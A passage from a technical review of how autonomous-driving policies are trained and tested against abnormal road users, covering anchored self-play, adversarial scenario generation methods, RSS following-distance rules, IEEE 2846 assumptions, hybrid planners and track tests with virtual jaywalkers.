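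Anchoring to human data did not improve every measure. The anchored policies left the road about twice as often as the unanchored one. With 30 minutes of human data, the anchored policy completed 96.8% of scenes without colliding or leaving the road, compared with 96.7% for the policy trained without human data.

Replayed traffic also favours a policy that drives like the recorded human, because gaps open where and when that person needed them. The unanchored policy drove much faster and was on average 13.3 m ahead of or behind the human's position, compared with 5.6 m for the anchored policy. Some of its extra collisions may have happened because the replayed drivers could not respond to a car in a different place from the human's. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that replay and IDM traffic are only stand-ins for people.

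Anchoring is unlikely to add violations. Assuming one junction encounter a minute and the Changsha rate of red-light running, 30 minutes of driving has about a 4% chance of including a red-light runner. The team also copied only the vehicle that made each recording, which is probably driven more carefully than most. Even if the anchor did contain violations, the extra term would barely penalise the policy for losing them. If the anchor runs a light once in 1,000 approaches and the policy does so once in a million, the divergence is about 0.006, compared with 0.83 if the anchor brakes 80% of the time in some ordinary situation and the policy brakes 20% of the time.

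*TerraZero* (2026) similarly objects that the imitation term in HR-PPO, an earlier anchored method, ties behaviour to the recorded driving and keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. *SHRED* (2026) also uses no recorded movements, but it gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own physics, rewards and goals. In GigaFlow, by contrast, a pedestrian is in effect a very small vehicle that has to steer, so it cannot turn on the spot as a person can.

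### Would any of them run a red light?

The approaches differ most in which violations they can produce and who decides how often.

| | SMART | GigaFlow | Self-play with a human anchor | IDM with random settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | What the recordings contain | Styles within the chosen range of rewards | Close to the anchor | Different gaps and speeds, same rules |
| Training cost | Four days on one H200 | Under ten days on eight A100s | 15 hours on one consumer card | None |
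| Red-light runners | Yes with random sampling, almost never with the most probable token | Yes, among drivers with a low penalty | Not defined, as the policy does not see lights | Only with a separate setting |
| Likely rate | At best the recorded rate, near 0.14% in the example | Perhaps several per cent of drivers at long red lights | Unknown | Whatever the developer chooses |

SMART scores 0.04 higher than the other of the first two on the 2023 realism score, and it is the only one of the four whose violation rate could come from measurement. This second advantage is partly theoretical, because nobody in these studies counted how often SMART's cars run lights. To check, a developer would have to simulate tens of thousands of approaches and compare the count with observations from real junctions. If the true rate were 0.14%, 10,000 approaches would give about 14 violations, too few to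 distinguish that rate from half that rate with much confidence.

Cornelisse and colleagues list road edges, lanes and other vehicles among the anchored system's inputs, but no traffic signals. Its cars cross a junction when they find a gap. Some of them would be running a red light at the real junction, but the simulator does not record this.

GigaFlow's rate is probably much too high for realistic traffic, but this matters less in training than in testing. In the earlier example of slowing at a junction, a policy that overestimates the violation rate loses at most 2 units per encounter, while the loss from underestimating it keeps growing. A developer estimating crashes, however, needs the true rate.

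How a violator drives matters as much as how often one appears. A GigaFlow agent with a low red-light penalty can see the light and the crossing traffic, and is usually still penalized for crashing, so it tends to run the light when the way is clear. A person who runs a light by mistake has often seen neither. The closest GigaFlow equivalent is an agent that has a low red-light penalty and also sometimes fails to see other vehicles. If 6.5% of drivers have a low enough penalty and 5% are inattentive, about 1 driver in 300 fits both descriptions, and such a driver causes danger only if the lapse happens at a red light with someone crossing. A great many of these encounters still occur over 1.6 billion km, but they arise by chance, whereas traffic agents trained to make the ego vehicle fail would seek them out.

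## Training against adversarial traffic

Adversarial training deliberately makes dangerous encounters common, whereas in GigaFlow they occur by chance. A second program searches for the behaviour that the current policy handles worst and puts it into the next training scene. All results in this section come from simulation, although many scenes start from recordings.

### The two-player objective

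As before, J(π, μ) is the expected total reward of a policy π among road users who behave according to μ. Adversarial training looks for the policy that achieves

max_π min_{μ ∈ M} J(π, μ)

M is the set of behaviours that the developer allows the simulated traffic to adopt. Training looks for the policy that gets the most reward when the traffic adopts the behaviour in M that is worst for that policy. If M contains only the IDM, this is ordinary training. If M contains the way people really drive, and the simulator is otherwise accurate, the policy's reward on the road cannot be lower than its worst-case reward in simulation.

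That guarantee is of little use if no policy can drive safely in the worst case. Suppose M includes a car that can swerve into the ego vehicle from the next lane at any moment. Every policy that moves then crashes in the worst case, so the best response is to stay parked.

Srinivasan and colleagues' motorway study showed that a policy trained among IDM cars fails against an adversary. They limited the adversary only through its reward. The adversarial car earned 1 point if the ego vehicle alone crashed and 0.5 if both did, and it lost 1 point if it alone crashed. It therefore earned twice as much for forcing the ego vehicle into a third car as for ramming it, but it still earned points for ramming. The reward did not require that the ego vehicle be able to avoid the crash.

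The study reports average rewards and survival times for the policy retrained among these adversaries but no collision rates, so it gives little idea of how much the extra robustness reduced the policy's performance in ordinary traffic.

Other work, such as *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different threat by perturbing the policy's observations while other cars behave normally.

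### One round of training

Most of the newer methods edit recorded scenes. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, and *From Attacks to Curricula* presents AlignADV. All three papers use scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in the MetaDrive simulator and compare their methods with CAT, a closed-loop adversarial training method from 2023.

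A round of training with SAGE goes roughly as follows.

1. The simulator loads a nine-second recorded scene and selects one vehicle as the attacker.
2. A forecasting model takes the first second of the scene and proposes 32 paths the attacker could follow.
3. The program compares each path with the one the policy drove most recently. It scores the danger and subtracts a penalty for implausible motion.
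4. The scene restarts with the attacker on the highest-scoring path. The policy drives, and training adjusts it according to the result.
5. The simulator moves on to another scene, and later attacks use the updated policy's own driving as their target.

The danger score gives 10(1 − t/8) points for a collision t seconds into the remaining eight, so a crash after two seconds earns 7.5 and one after six seconds earns 2.5. If the vehicles don't collide but their centres come within 5 m, the score is 0.37. Nie and colleagues reward early collisions because they are more critical and harder to avoid. This also pushes the attacker towards crashes that leave the policy no time to respond.

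The attacker's path is fixed once the scene begins, so the policy can easily escape by changing its speed. Suppose the attacker crosses the ego vehicle's route 40 m ahead after four seconds, because the ego vehicle previously got there at 10 m/s. If the policy now drives at 8 m/s, it arrives a second later and the attacker may already have gone. The policy has then avoided a collision without learning to recognise the danger. If the attacker adjusts its path to the new speed, the policy can escape again by slowing down further.

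### Why the attacker needs limits

If an attacker drives into the side of the ego vehicle whatever the policy does, braking, steering and accelerating all receive the same penalty, so the policy does not learn to choose one over the others.

Other attacks can be avoided only by driving very slowly. Suppose the policy earns 50 points for driving through a scene at normal speed without crashing, loses 50 if it crashes, and earns 20 if it crawls. If a share q of scenes contains an attack that only crawling avoids, normal driving earns 50 − 100q on average, so crawling is better once q exceeds 30%. SAGE raises the share of altered scenes from 10% to 90% by the middle of training. At that point, crawling would be better if more than a third of the attacks were of this kind.

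Nie and colleagues found that policies drove more slowly after training with two less restricted attackers. One, CAT, picks whichever proposed path is most likely to cause a collision. The other is a hand-written rule that bends the attacker's path towards the ego vehicle's future route. The table gives results in scenes with SAGE's strongest attacks.

| Training | Collision rate | Route completed | Average speed, compared with replay only |
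|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay only | 44% | 62% | – |
| Hand-written attacker | 33% | 50% | 32% lower |
| CAT | 37% | 58% | 22% lower |
| SAGE | 31% | 69% | 2% higher |

The hand-written attacker also caused the most crashes, hitting a trained policy's car in 66% of scenes, compared with 30% for CAT and 28% for SAGE. But the policy that trained against it completed only half of its route, so an attacker's success rate is a poor measure of its value for training.

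The slowdown may depend on the learning algorithm. Nie and colleagues used only TD3, while the ADV-0 experiments averaged results over six algorithms. In the ADV-0 experiments, policies trained against a hand-written attacker completed 64% of the route in SAGE's scenes, compared with 63% for replay-only training.

### Keeping attacks likely

One way to limit the attacker is to favour paths that a traffic model considers likely. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* derives the ideal attacker under such a limit:

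P(path) ∝ P₀(path) × exp(−J/τ)

P₀ is the path's probability under a model trained on recordings, J is the reward the policy would earn against it, and τ is a "temperature" that sets the balance between P₀ and J. For example, the attacker may have three options.

| Path | Probability P₀ | Policy's reward J | Chosen at τ = 10 | Chosen at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 90% | 50 | 51% | 3% |
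| Cut in | 9.9% | 30 | 41% | 19% |
| Swerve head-on | 0.1% | 0 | 8% | 78% |

Training consists mostly of ordinary driving and cut-ins at the higher temperature, and mostly of head-on swerves at the lower one. In the ADV-0 experiments, which used a different reward scale, a temperature of 0.1 worked best. Lower values hurt performance, probably because the attacks overwhelmed the policy early in training. At 5.0, the attacks were close to random.

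ADV-0 uses the policy's whole reward as J, so an attack can also succeed by making the ego vehicle stall at a junction or leave its route. Simulating every candidate path would take too long, so it estimates J by comparing each path's geometry with the policy's recent drives. Attacks chosen this way left the policy with an average reward of 29.9, compared with 27.6 for the worst attacks found by full simulation.

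The paper also proves that a policy's reward in real traffic is at least its reward among the attackers minus a term that grows with the difference between the attackers and the recordings. The proof assumes that real traffic also stays close to the recordings. With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum value of 50 and a modest difference of 0.1 (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the subtracted term is about 2,200. This is far more than the maximum value, so the guarantee is too loose to use, as is the simulation lemma's.

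A likelihood limit also reproduces the gaps in the recordings. If the traffic model gives red-light running almost no probability, the attacker will seldom run red lights unless the temperature is low, and a low temperature also allows other improbable paths.

### Checking and ranking the paths

SAGE treats a path as infeasible if the attacker leaves the road or hits a background vehicle, however effective the attack would be. It also applies a gradual penalty to motion that looks unnatural, such as spinning on the spot or accelerating, braking or cornering too hard. The braking penalty becomes noticeable near 7 m/s², so the attacker can still stop abruptly. None of the checks covers traffic lights, so a path through a red light could pass.

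To build these limits into the forecasting model, Nie and colleagues use preference alignment, a technique from language-model training. For each scene, the model proposes 32 paths, and the program forms pairs in which one path is better. A feasible path always beats an infeasible one, and between two feasible paths the one with the better balance of danger and plausibility wins. Training then reduces

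loss = −log σ(β [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here w is the better path and l is the worse one. p is the model's current probability for a path, and p₀ is its probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant (0.05 in SAGE). The loss falls when the better path becomes more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the original model.

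The team trains two versions of the model, one that favours danger and one that favours plausibility, and mixes their network weights. A developer can then make the attacks milder or harsher by changing the mix, without retraining the model. As the dangerous version's share rises, an attacker that was keeping to its lane begins to cut in sharply or brake suddenly. During policy training, that share starts in the middle of its range and rises gradually, so the policy trains on milder attacks first.

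SAGE's attacks received a much lower penalty for unnatural behaviour than CAT's (1.4 compared with 8.9, when the ego vehicle replays its recorded path). This comparison favours SAGE because Nie and colleagues trained it to reduce the same penalty. However, the accelerations of SAGE's attackers differed more from recorded driving than those of CAT's attackers. Nie and colleagues attribute such differences to coherent but rare behaviour. They may also arise because the penalty barely distinguishes gentle braking from fairly hard braking.

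ADV-0 also uses preference pairs, but it keeps creating new ones as the policy improves. Adding this step to ADV-0 training reduced the average crash rate across normal traffic and four kinds of attack from 25.8% to 24.0% of test scenes.

### Choosing scenes the policy can learn from

A plausible path can still cause an unavoidable crash. AlignADV therefore tests each proposed path against its expert program, which has access to every other vehicle's upcoming movements. The path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and covers at least 85% of its own route. Preference alignment then trains the forecasting model to propose solvable paths.

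This reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606, or about 4% of all proposed paths, to 20. The average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the attacks remained close encounters. Because the attacker picks the most dangerous paths, unsolvable ones may have made up much more than 4% of the attacks that the policy would have faced.

The 85% rule may also remove useful scenes. The expert does not steer round obstacles, so if the car ahead brakes to a standstill and stays there, the expert can stop safely and still fall short of 85%. The scene then counts as unsolvable, although stopping was the right response.

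AlignADV also chooses which scenes to train on next. A second network predicts the policy's chance of success in each scene, partly from how the policy steers and accelerates in 149 standard situations. AlignADV then weights each scene by one minus that chance. If the predictions for three scenes are 90%, 50% and 10%, AlignADV selects them about 7%, 33% and 60% of the time. This favours scenes where the policy nearly always fails, so it makes sense only if impossible scenes have already been removed.

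The predictor is right about 73% of the time overall, and 88.5% of the time in the tenth of cases where it is most confident of failure. With both the solvability filter and this selection, AlignADV reached a crash rate below 16% in normal traffic after about 564,000 training steps, compared with 950,000 for CAT.

### The price in normal traffic

Training against attackers could make a policy worse in ordinary traffic. The ADV-0 and AlignADV experiments report results in both ordinary and adversarial traffic. The adversarial column for the first four rows uses ADV-0's own attacks.

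| Experiment | Training | Collisions, normal | Collisions, adversarial | Route completed, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | Log replay only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 69% |
| ADV-0 | Hand-written attacker | 20.1% | 33.1% | 68% |
| ADV-0 | CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 72% |
| ADV-0 | ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 74% |
| AlignADV | Log replay only | 18.7% | 40.3% | 74% |
| AlignADV | CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% | 76% |
| AlignADV | Solvable attacks, random selection | 14.8% | 33.3% | 78% |
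| AlignADV | Solvable attacks, selected by difficulty | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79% |

In both experiments, every form of adversarial training also reduced collisions in normal traffic. Only training against the hand-written attacker reduced the distance covered in normal traffic, by one percentage point, which is well within the variation between training runs.

Some of the differences between methods are also small. AlignADV's test set has 98 scenes, so the 2.5-point advantage of solvable attacks over CAT in adversarial traffic is only two or three scenes per run. In normal traffic, the advantage is about one scene. Selecting scenes by difficulty added another three points in normal traffic.

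Adversarial training may have left normal driving no worse partly because these policies are weak. They trained on a few hundred short scenes and still crashed in at least 11.8% of normal ones, whereas GigaFlow's policy collided in 1.3% of its nuPlan scenes. The benchmarks differ, but a policy that crashes as often as these do in ordinary traffic has much to gain from any extra variety in its training. A policy that already drives well has less to gain and could lose more by becoming cautious, but none of these experiments included such a policy.

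*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement with a different method, also called SAGE. During training, a network predicts danger a few moments ahead. When the predicted danger is too high, a separately trained expert policy takes over, and the learner copies what it does. The learner therefore gets an example of how to escape a dangerous encounter, whereas ordinary training would only penalise it.

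On 100 test scenes, this policy collided in 8.8% of normal scenes and 13.2% of adversarial ones. A policy trained with SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, collided in 21.2% and 43.8%. The new policy was about 5% slower in both kinds of traffic.

SAC is a weak comparison because the reward subtracted only 1 point for a crash and 10 for leaving the road, while the new method added a much heavier penalty for both. FNI-RL, an earlier method that also predicts danger, is a fairer comparison. It collided in 12.4% of normal scenes and 29.0% of adversarial ones.

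### Attackers the policy has not met

A policy trained against one attacker may have adapted only to that attacker, as self-play policies adapt to copies of themselves. Nie and colleagues checked for this by testing each policy against the other methods' attacks in scenes held out from training. The table gives the collision rates.

| Trained against | SAGE's attacks | CAT's attacks | Hand-written attacks |
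|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| Hand-written attacker | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% |

Each policy did best, relative to the others, against the attacker it had trained with, which supports the objection. CAT training reduced collisions by about a third against CAT's own attacks but by only about a sixth against the other two attackers. Still, every adversarially trained policy outperformed the replay-only policy against every attacker. SAGE's advantage carried over best to attackers it hadn't trained with, perhaps because its training covered a range of intensities.

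The ADV-0 experiments are larger, with six learning algorithms and five training runs for each. Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed in 27% of scenes with CAT's attacks, compared with 37% after replay-only training. The rate fell from 34% to 26% with SAGE's attacks and from 31% to 22% with hand-written ones. These relative reductions of 22 to 30% are similar to or larger than the 23% reduction against ADV-0's own attacks. Training against CAT also gave no special advantage against CAT's attacks, so the pattern in the smaller study does not always hold.

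These results make it unlikely that the policies learned only one attacker's behaviour, but the attackers have much in common. Each one redirects a vehicle in a Waymo scene towards the ego vehicle, and CAT and SAGE start from the same forecasting model. The teams behind SAGE, ADV-0 and AlignADV also overlap, so their results do not independently confirm one another. AlignADV has no comparable test against other methods' attackers.

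ADV-0 used recorded high-risk Waymo scenes, held out from training, to test policies without an attacker. These included scenes with very short times to collision, braking harder than 4 m/s² or unusual paths. When the surrounding traffic could react, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of the scenes, compared with 90% after replay-only training and 83% after CAT. Their average minimum time to collision was 0.99 seconds, compared with 0.59 after replay-only training.

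This is the best evidence so far that adversarial training helps with behaviour that no attacker produced. But a near miss here means coming close without colliding, so the figures do not measure how many crashes the training prevented. The averages also combine several kinds of danger, with no separate result for sudden braking.

A harder test would use behaviour that the attacker could not have produced in training, as the 2022 study of signalised junctions did with speeding and wrong-lane drivers. For example, a policy trained against redirected cars could be tested on a car ahead that stops on an empty road, a driver who runs a red light without speeding up, or a child who steps out from behind a van. None of the comparisons between attackers includes these cases.

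## Safety rules and assumptions applied while driving

Adversarial training can prepare a policy only for behaviour that the attacker can produce. Other remedies leave the learned policy mostly unchanged and limit what it may do on the road. A rule can require a minimum distance, a rule-based planner can do most of the driving, or a detector can hand over control when a situation looks unfamiliar.

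Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue for rules partly because simulation cannot establish that a driving policy is safe. Even if a simulator correctly predicts one policy's accident rate, it may be wrong about a revised policy that very occasionally does something odd and confuses human drivers, because the simulated drivers may not react as people do.

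Three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). Under RSS, a vehicle should never cause a crash and should allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS does not guarantee that the vehicle will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on all sides cannot stop other cars from hitting it.

### The following-distance formula

RSS requires a gap large enough for the ego vehicle to stop in time even if it reacts late and the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. In the notation of this example, the formula in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) is

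d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

- v is the ego vehicle's speed, and v_f is the speed of the car ahead.
- ρ is the ego vehicle's response time.
- a is the hardest the ego vehicle might accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking that the ego vehicle can be relied on to achieve.
- b_f is the hardest braking expected of the car ahead.

The first three terms add up to the distance the ego vehicle covers before it stops. The last term is the stopping distance of the car ahead.

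Suppose the ego vehicle and the car ahead both travel at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to respond. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, it covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 36.75 m, for a total of 47 m. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, so the safe gap is 22 m.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies parts of RSS, explains that a vehicle must carry out a "proper response", here braking, whenever the gap is too short. A policy that had learned in calm traffic to follow at 5 m would therefore have to drop back to 22 m, even if it had never encountered an emergency stop.

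The 22 m gap depends on how hard the developer expects the car ahead to brake. The table varies only this assumption. It also shows how much traffic a lane could carry if every driver kept the resulting gap, for cars 5 m long.

| Assumed braking of the car ahead | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 13.7 m | 3,860 |
| 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| 10 m/s² | 27.0 m | 2,250 |
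| Stops instantly | 47.0 m | 1,380 |

If the developer assumes a maximum of 6 m/s² and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the ego vehicle could hit it at a closing speed of about 11.5 m/s while obeying the rule exactly. The same dependence on assumed braking produced the earlier range of 0.6 m to 10 m for a prompt driver with strong brakes. In RSS, the assumption is an explicit number that a regulator can read and dispute, whereas in a policy trained among calm lead drivers it is implicit in the network.

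The formula can also miss a collision that happens before the cars stop when the leader brakes gently, because it compares only their stopping positions. For a leader that brakes at 4 m/s², it gives a negative safe gap, although the actual gap would shrink by 3 m before the ego vehicle matched the leader's speed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that developers should settle such values with regulators. One precedent is a German rule cited in a presentation by IEEE (2022), an engineering association that writes technical standards. The rule lets a system assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives a gap of 27 m in the example.

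RSS also makes assumptions about how others respond. *Slow Down, Move Over* explains that when two cars approach each other in the same lane, both are responsible for avoiding the collision. The safe distance is based on the assumption that both drivers will respond after a reaction time, but a driver asleep at the wheel would not.

### Putting the rule round a learned policy

*Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) uses an RSS distance to mask the actions of a learned policy. The policy chooses between keeping its current state, accelerating, decelerating, and changing lane to the left or right. The mask sets the probability of accelerating to zero if the gap ahead is too short, and the probability of changing lane to zero if a car in the target lane is too close. The paper reports far fewer collisions, based on simulations and experiments with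 a real vehicle. The surrounding cars in its SUMO simulations followed the IDM.

The published mask is weaker than RSS in two ways. When the gap ahead is too short, it forbids accelerating but does not require braking. It also forbids decelerating when the car behind is too close. With cars close in front, behind and on both sides, the policy can only keep its current state, so it cannot brake even if the car in front brakes to a standstill.

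He and colleagues applied the mask during training as well as testing. A policy trained this way may never learn to keep a safe distance by itself, which matters if a developer later removes the mask or changes its values.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, extends explicit assumptions to more situations. The IEEE presentation, given three months earlier, defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several common scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions a developer must consider, such as a limit on how fast a pedestrian moves or how hard a car brakes. The presentation names these limits but gives no values.

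Red-light running meets this definition because researchers have measured how often it happens. The junction scenario includes a vehicle going against its signal, and the crosswalk scenario includes a pedestrian crossing against the signal. A developer who follows the standard therefore cannot assume that everyone stops at red.

The limits can still leave out the most dangerous drivers. The sample assumptions for a junction with a clear view include a maximum response time for other road users and a minimum rate of braking. If the developer sets these at one second and 4 m/s², a crossing car travelling at 15 m/s would be assumed to stop within about 43 m, so the ego vehicle could treat one 50 m away as harmless. But if its driver were looking at a phone and didn't brake, the car would reach the crossing point 3.3 seconds later, still at 15 m/s.

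The choice of value matters even more for hidden pedestrians. The presentation lists walking and running speeds from published research. The table applies four of them to the earlier case of a person who emerges from behind a van, 2 m from the ego vehicle's path. The vehicle again reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s².

| Assumed pedestrian speed | What the research measured | Warning time | Highest speed from which the vehicle can stop |
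|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | Average at a crosswalk without signals | 1.33 s | 11.7 m/s |
| 1.8 m/s | Average for jaywalkers at a junction | 1.11 s | 8.6 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s | Average peak speed when jogging | 0.80 s | 4.2 m/s |
| 4.6 m/s | Fastest in the study of jaywalkers | 0.43 s | None |

The presentation also lists a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, roughly a world-class sprinter's top speed. Driving would be impossible if the car had to plan for someone that fast beside every parked van, but assuming an average walking speed doesn't account for a child who runs.

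The initial scenarios cover hidden road users at junctions and pedestrians in or near crosswalks. Someone who steps out between parked cars mid-block fits neither description well, though IEEE says the list is not exhaustive and developers can combine the scenarios.

The IEEE working group's page, *WG*, excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee overall safety. In the Tempe crash, the software repeatedly misclassified the woman, so an assumed limit on pedestrian speed would not have helped unless the system had also applied it to unknown objects.

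IEEE (2024) has since published IEEE 3321, a guide to choosing values for a particular context, updating them as a scene develops and checking them. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) also used the standard's method to express assumptions about other road users as numerical limits. If a developer derives such limits from recordings of ordinary driving, the limits will not account for behaviour missing from those recordings, and learned traffic models have the same problem.

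### A rule-based planner with a learned reserve

A hybrid planner divides the driving between rules and a learned policy. Distelzweig and colleagues built one, called PDM+PPO, by combining two planners from BehaviorBench, PDM-Closed and the self-play policy. They trained the self-play policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes PDM-Closed, which first chooses among 15 four-second proposals. The proposals combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane.

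The hybrid follows the best of the 15 proposals unless they all score zero, because each would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. In that case, the learned policy takes over. The program simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and carries out the one with the best score.

The table compares the three planners on BehaviorBench's Interactive1k scenes.

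| | PDM-Closed | Learned policy | PDM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, IDM traffic | 23.99 | 46.69 | 48.49 |
| Reached the goal, IDM traffic | 24.8% | 80.2% | 66.7% |
| At-fault collisions, IDM traffic | 1.7% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| At-fault collisions, SMART traffic | 1.0% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| At-fault collisions, log replay | 3.1% | 21.2% | 14.6% |

In IDM traffic, the hybrid scored only 1.8 points more than the learned policy but had far fewer collisions. It reached its goal less often, but offset this by driving more smoothly and keeping to its lane. In SMART traffic and log replay, it collided more often than PDM-Closed, so adding the rules did not remove the learned policy's dependence on other drivers making room.

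Both stages forecast that every other road user will keep a constant velocity. This works better for some abnormal behaviour than for others. A car approaching a red light at a steady speed is forecast to run it, which is a cautious guess, although BehaviorBench has no traffic lights and so cannot test this. But the forecast never includes a sudden stop. If a car at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s², it is 4 m short of its forecast position after one second and 55 m short after four. A pedestrian standing at the kerb is forecast to stay there.

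The order of control also matters in an emergency. If the car ahead brakes so hard that all 15 proposals end in a collision, the hybrid gives control to the learned policy, which may never have been trained on that situation. The check can choose only among eight of the policy's 91 actions, so the hybrid cannot brake hard if hard braking is not one of those eight.

When Distelzweig and colleagues extended the check on the learned policy's actions beyond one second, scores on the interactive scenes gradually fell. They attribute the drop to the forecasts, which assume other drivers never respond to the ego vehicle and so make it too cautious.

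### Detecting an unfamiliar situation

A vehicle can also let its learned policy drive until something looks wrong. The takeover method of Hu and colleagues does this with a danger signal, which combines two outputs from a group of prediction networks:

danger = β × predicted chance of a violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty

A takeover begins when the signal exceeds a threshold. This threshold falls when recent predictions have been wrong, so a takeover begins at a lower level of danger in unfamiliar surroundings. For example, if β is 0.5, the predicted chance of a violation is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.7, the signal is 0.5. This would trigger a takeover in unfamiliar traffic with a threshold of 0.4, but not in familiar traffic with a threshold of 0.8.

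The prediction error appears only after another road user has begun to depart from the predicted behaviour. Suppose the networks predict that a crossing car travelling at 15 m/s will brake at 4 m/s² for its red light. If the car keeps its speed instead, it is only half a metre ahead of its predicted position after half a second, and 2 m ahead after one second. A detector that reacts to a half-metre error would also react to many drivers who merely brake late.

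The uncertainty measure may also miss unfamiliar situations. It averages each network's estimate of its own uncertainty and does not measure how much the networks disagree. All of them could make confident but wrong predictions about behaviour absent from their training. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may be unreliable in highly atypical situations, where a vehicle most needs it.

The tests used a small wheeled robot indoors, with 20 runs in each of four layouts. In one layout, another vehicle repeatedly moved across the robot's path. Using the method, the robot reached its goal in all 20 of these runs, compared with 11 for a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and 8 for a conventional planner. It averaged only 0.43 m/s, so it had far more time to react than a car would.

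Neither this result nor the lower collision rates in simulated adversarial traffic shows how much detection alone would help on the road. The policy had also learned from the takeovers, so some or all of the improvement came from better training. A vehicle that meets behaviour nobody prepared for also has no separately trained expert to take over, and may only be able to slow down or stop.

Falling back to caution can itself cause collisions, because dangerous encounters are so rare that most alarms may be false. The earlier junction example had 70 dangerous encounters in a million. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of these and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless encounters. It catches 63 dangerous encounters and raises about 10,000 false alarms. If braking prevents a collision in 80% of those 63 cases, it prevents about 50 collisions. But if one false alarm in 200 leads to a rear-end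 collision, the false alarms cause about 50 collisions and cancel the benefit.

### The cost of planning for the worst

Traffic would stop if every vehicle had to be ready for everything that others could physically do. If the ego vehicle needs four seconds to cross a junction, including a safety margin, a car approaching at a steady 15 m/s must be at least 60 m away. If that car might accelerate at 4 m/s², it must be at least 92 m away, and a busy road may seldom have such a gap. On a narrow two-way road, any oncoming driver could swerve across too late for the ego vehicle to stop, so the only safe choice would be not to drive there.

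Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make usefulness a requirement of RSS for this reason. They warn that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

Hesitation can also cause collisions. Distelzweig and colleagues tested their cautious, normal and aggressive policies on the ego vehicle among simulated IDM cars. The aggressive policy collided most often, but the cautious one collided slightly more often than the normal one. They suggest that hesitating in dense traffic led to unsafe encounters. The effect may be smaller among attentive human drivers, who respond earlier than IDM cars to a vehicle halfway into their lane.

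A developer can limit the delay caused by stricter assumptions by applying them only where they are most likely to matter. In the earlier example, allowing for a jogging pedestrian behind every parked van limits the ego vehicle to 4.2 m/s. Compared with driving at 11 m/s, this adds about 15 seconds along 100 m of parked cars outside a school, but more than 12 minutes over a 5 km trip.

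## Evidence from test tracks and public roads

Almost all the results so far come from simulators. To check directly whether they hold on the road, researchers would train two policies that differ only in their simulated traffic, put both in real cars, and have people run red lights or step out in front of the cars. Having people do this would be unethical, so the evidence is less direct and comes mainly from real cars that react to virtual people and from the crash records of driverless fleets.

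Huang and colleagues trained a driving policy in the CARLA simulator and ran it on a full-size Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, with no training on real driving data. The van followed another vehicle, avoided obstacles and handled stop signs. Their method converts real camera images and control commands into the form used in the simulator, which addresses the sensor and dynamics gaps between simulation and reality. These tasks are routine, so they provide little evidence of how the policy would respond to a driver who behaves abnormally.

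### Real cars and virtual jaywalkers

In *Sim-on-Wheels*, Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023) drove a small electric car round a closed track and inserted virtual people and vehicles into its camera images. When the car braked for a virtual person, its brakes, tyres and computing delays were real, but no pedestrian was at risk.

The team tested two driving programs. One combined ready-made recognition networks with a hand-written planner, which stopped if it predicted a collision and otherwise drove at 2 m/s (about 7 km/h). The other was a policy that controlled the brake and had learned by imitation from about 400 recordings of human drivers braking for obstacles and jaywalkers. The table gives the collision rate and the average time to reach the goal.

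| Virtual hazard | Hand-written planner | Imitation-learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0%, 53 s | 33%, 28 s |
| Car running a red light | 0%, 86 s | 33%, 23 s |
| Jaywalker in plain view | 12.5%, 34 s | 87.5%, 20 s |
| Jaywalker hidden at first | 96%, 38 s | 58%, 29 s |

The planner had a perfect record against red-light runners, but its average time of 86 seconds suggests that the car often failed to get through the junction. A run in which the car never reached its goal counted as 100 seconds.

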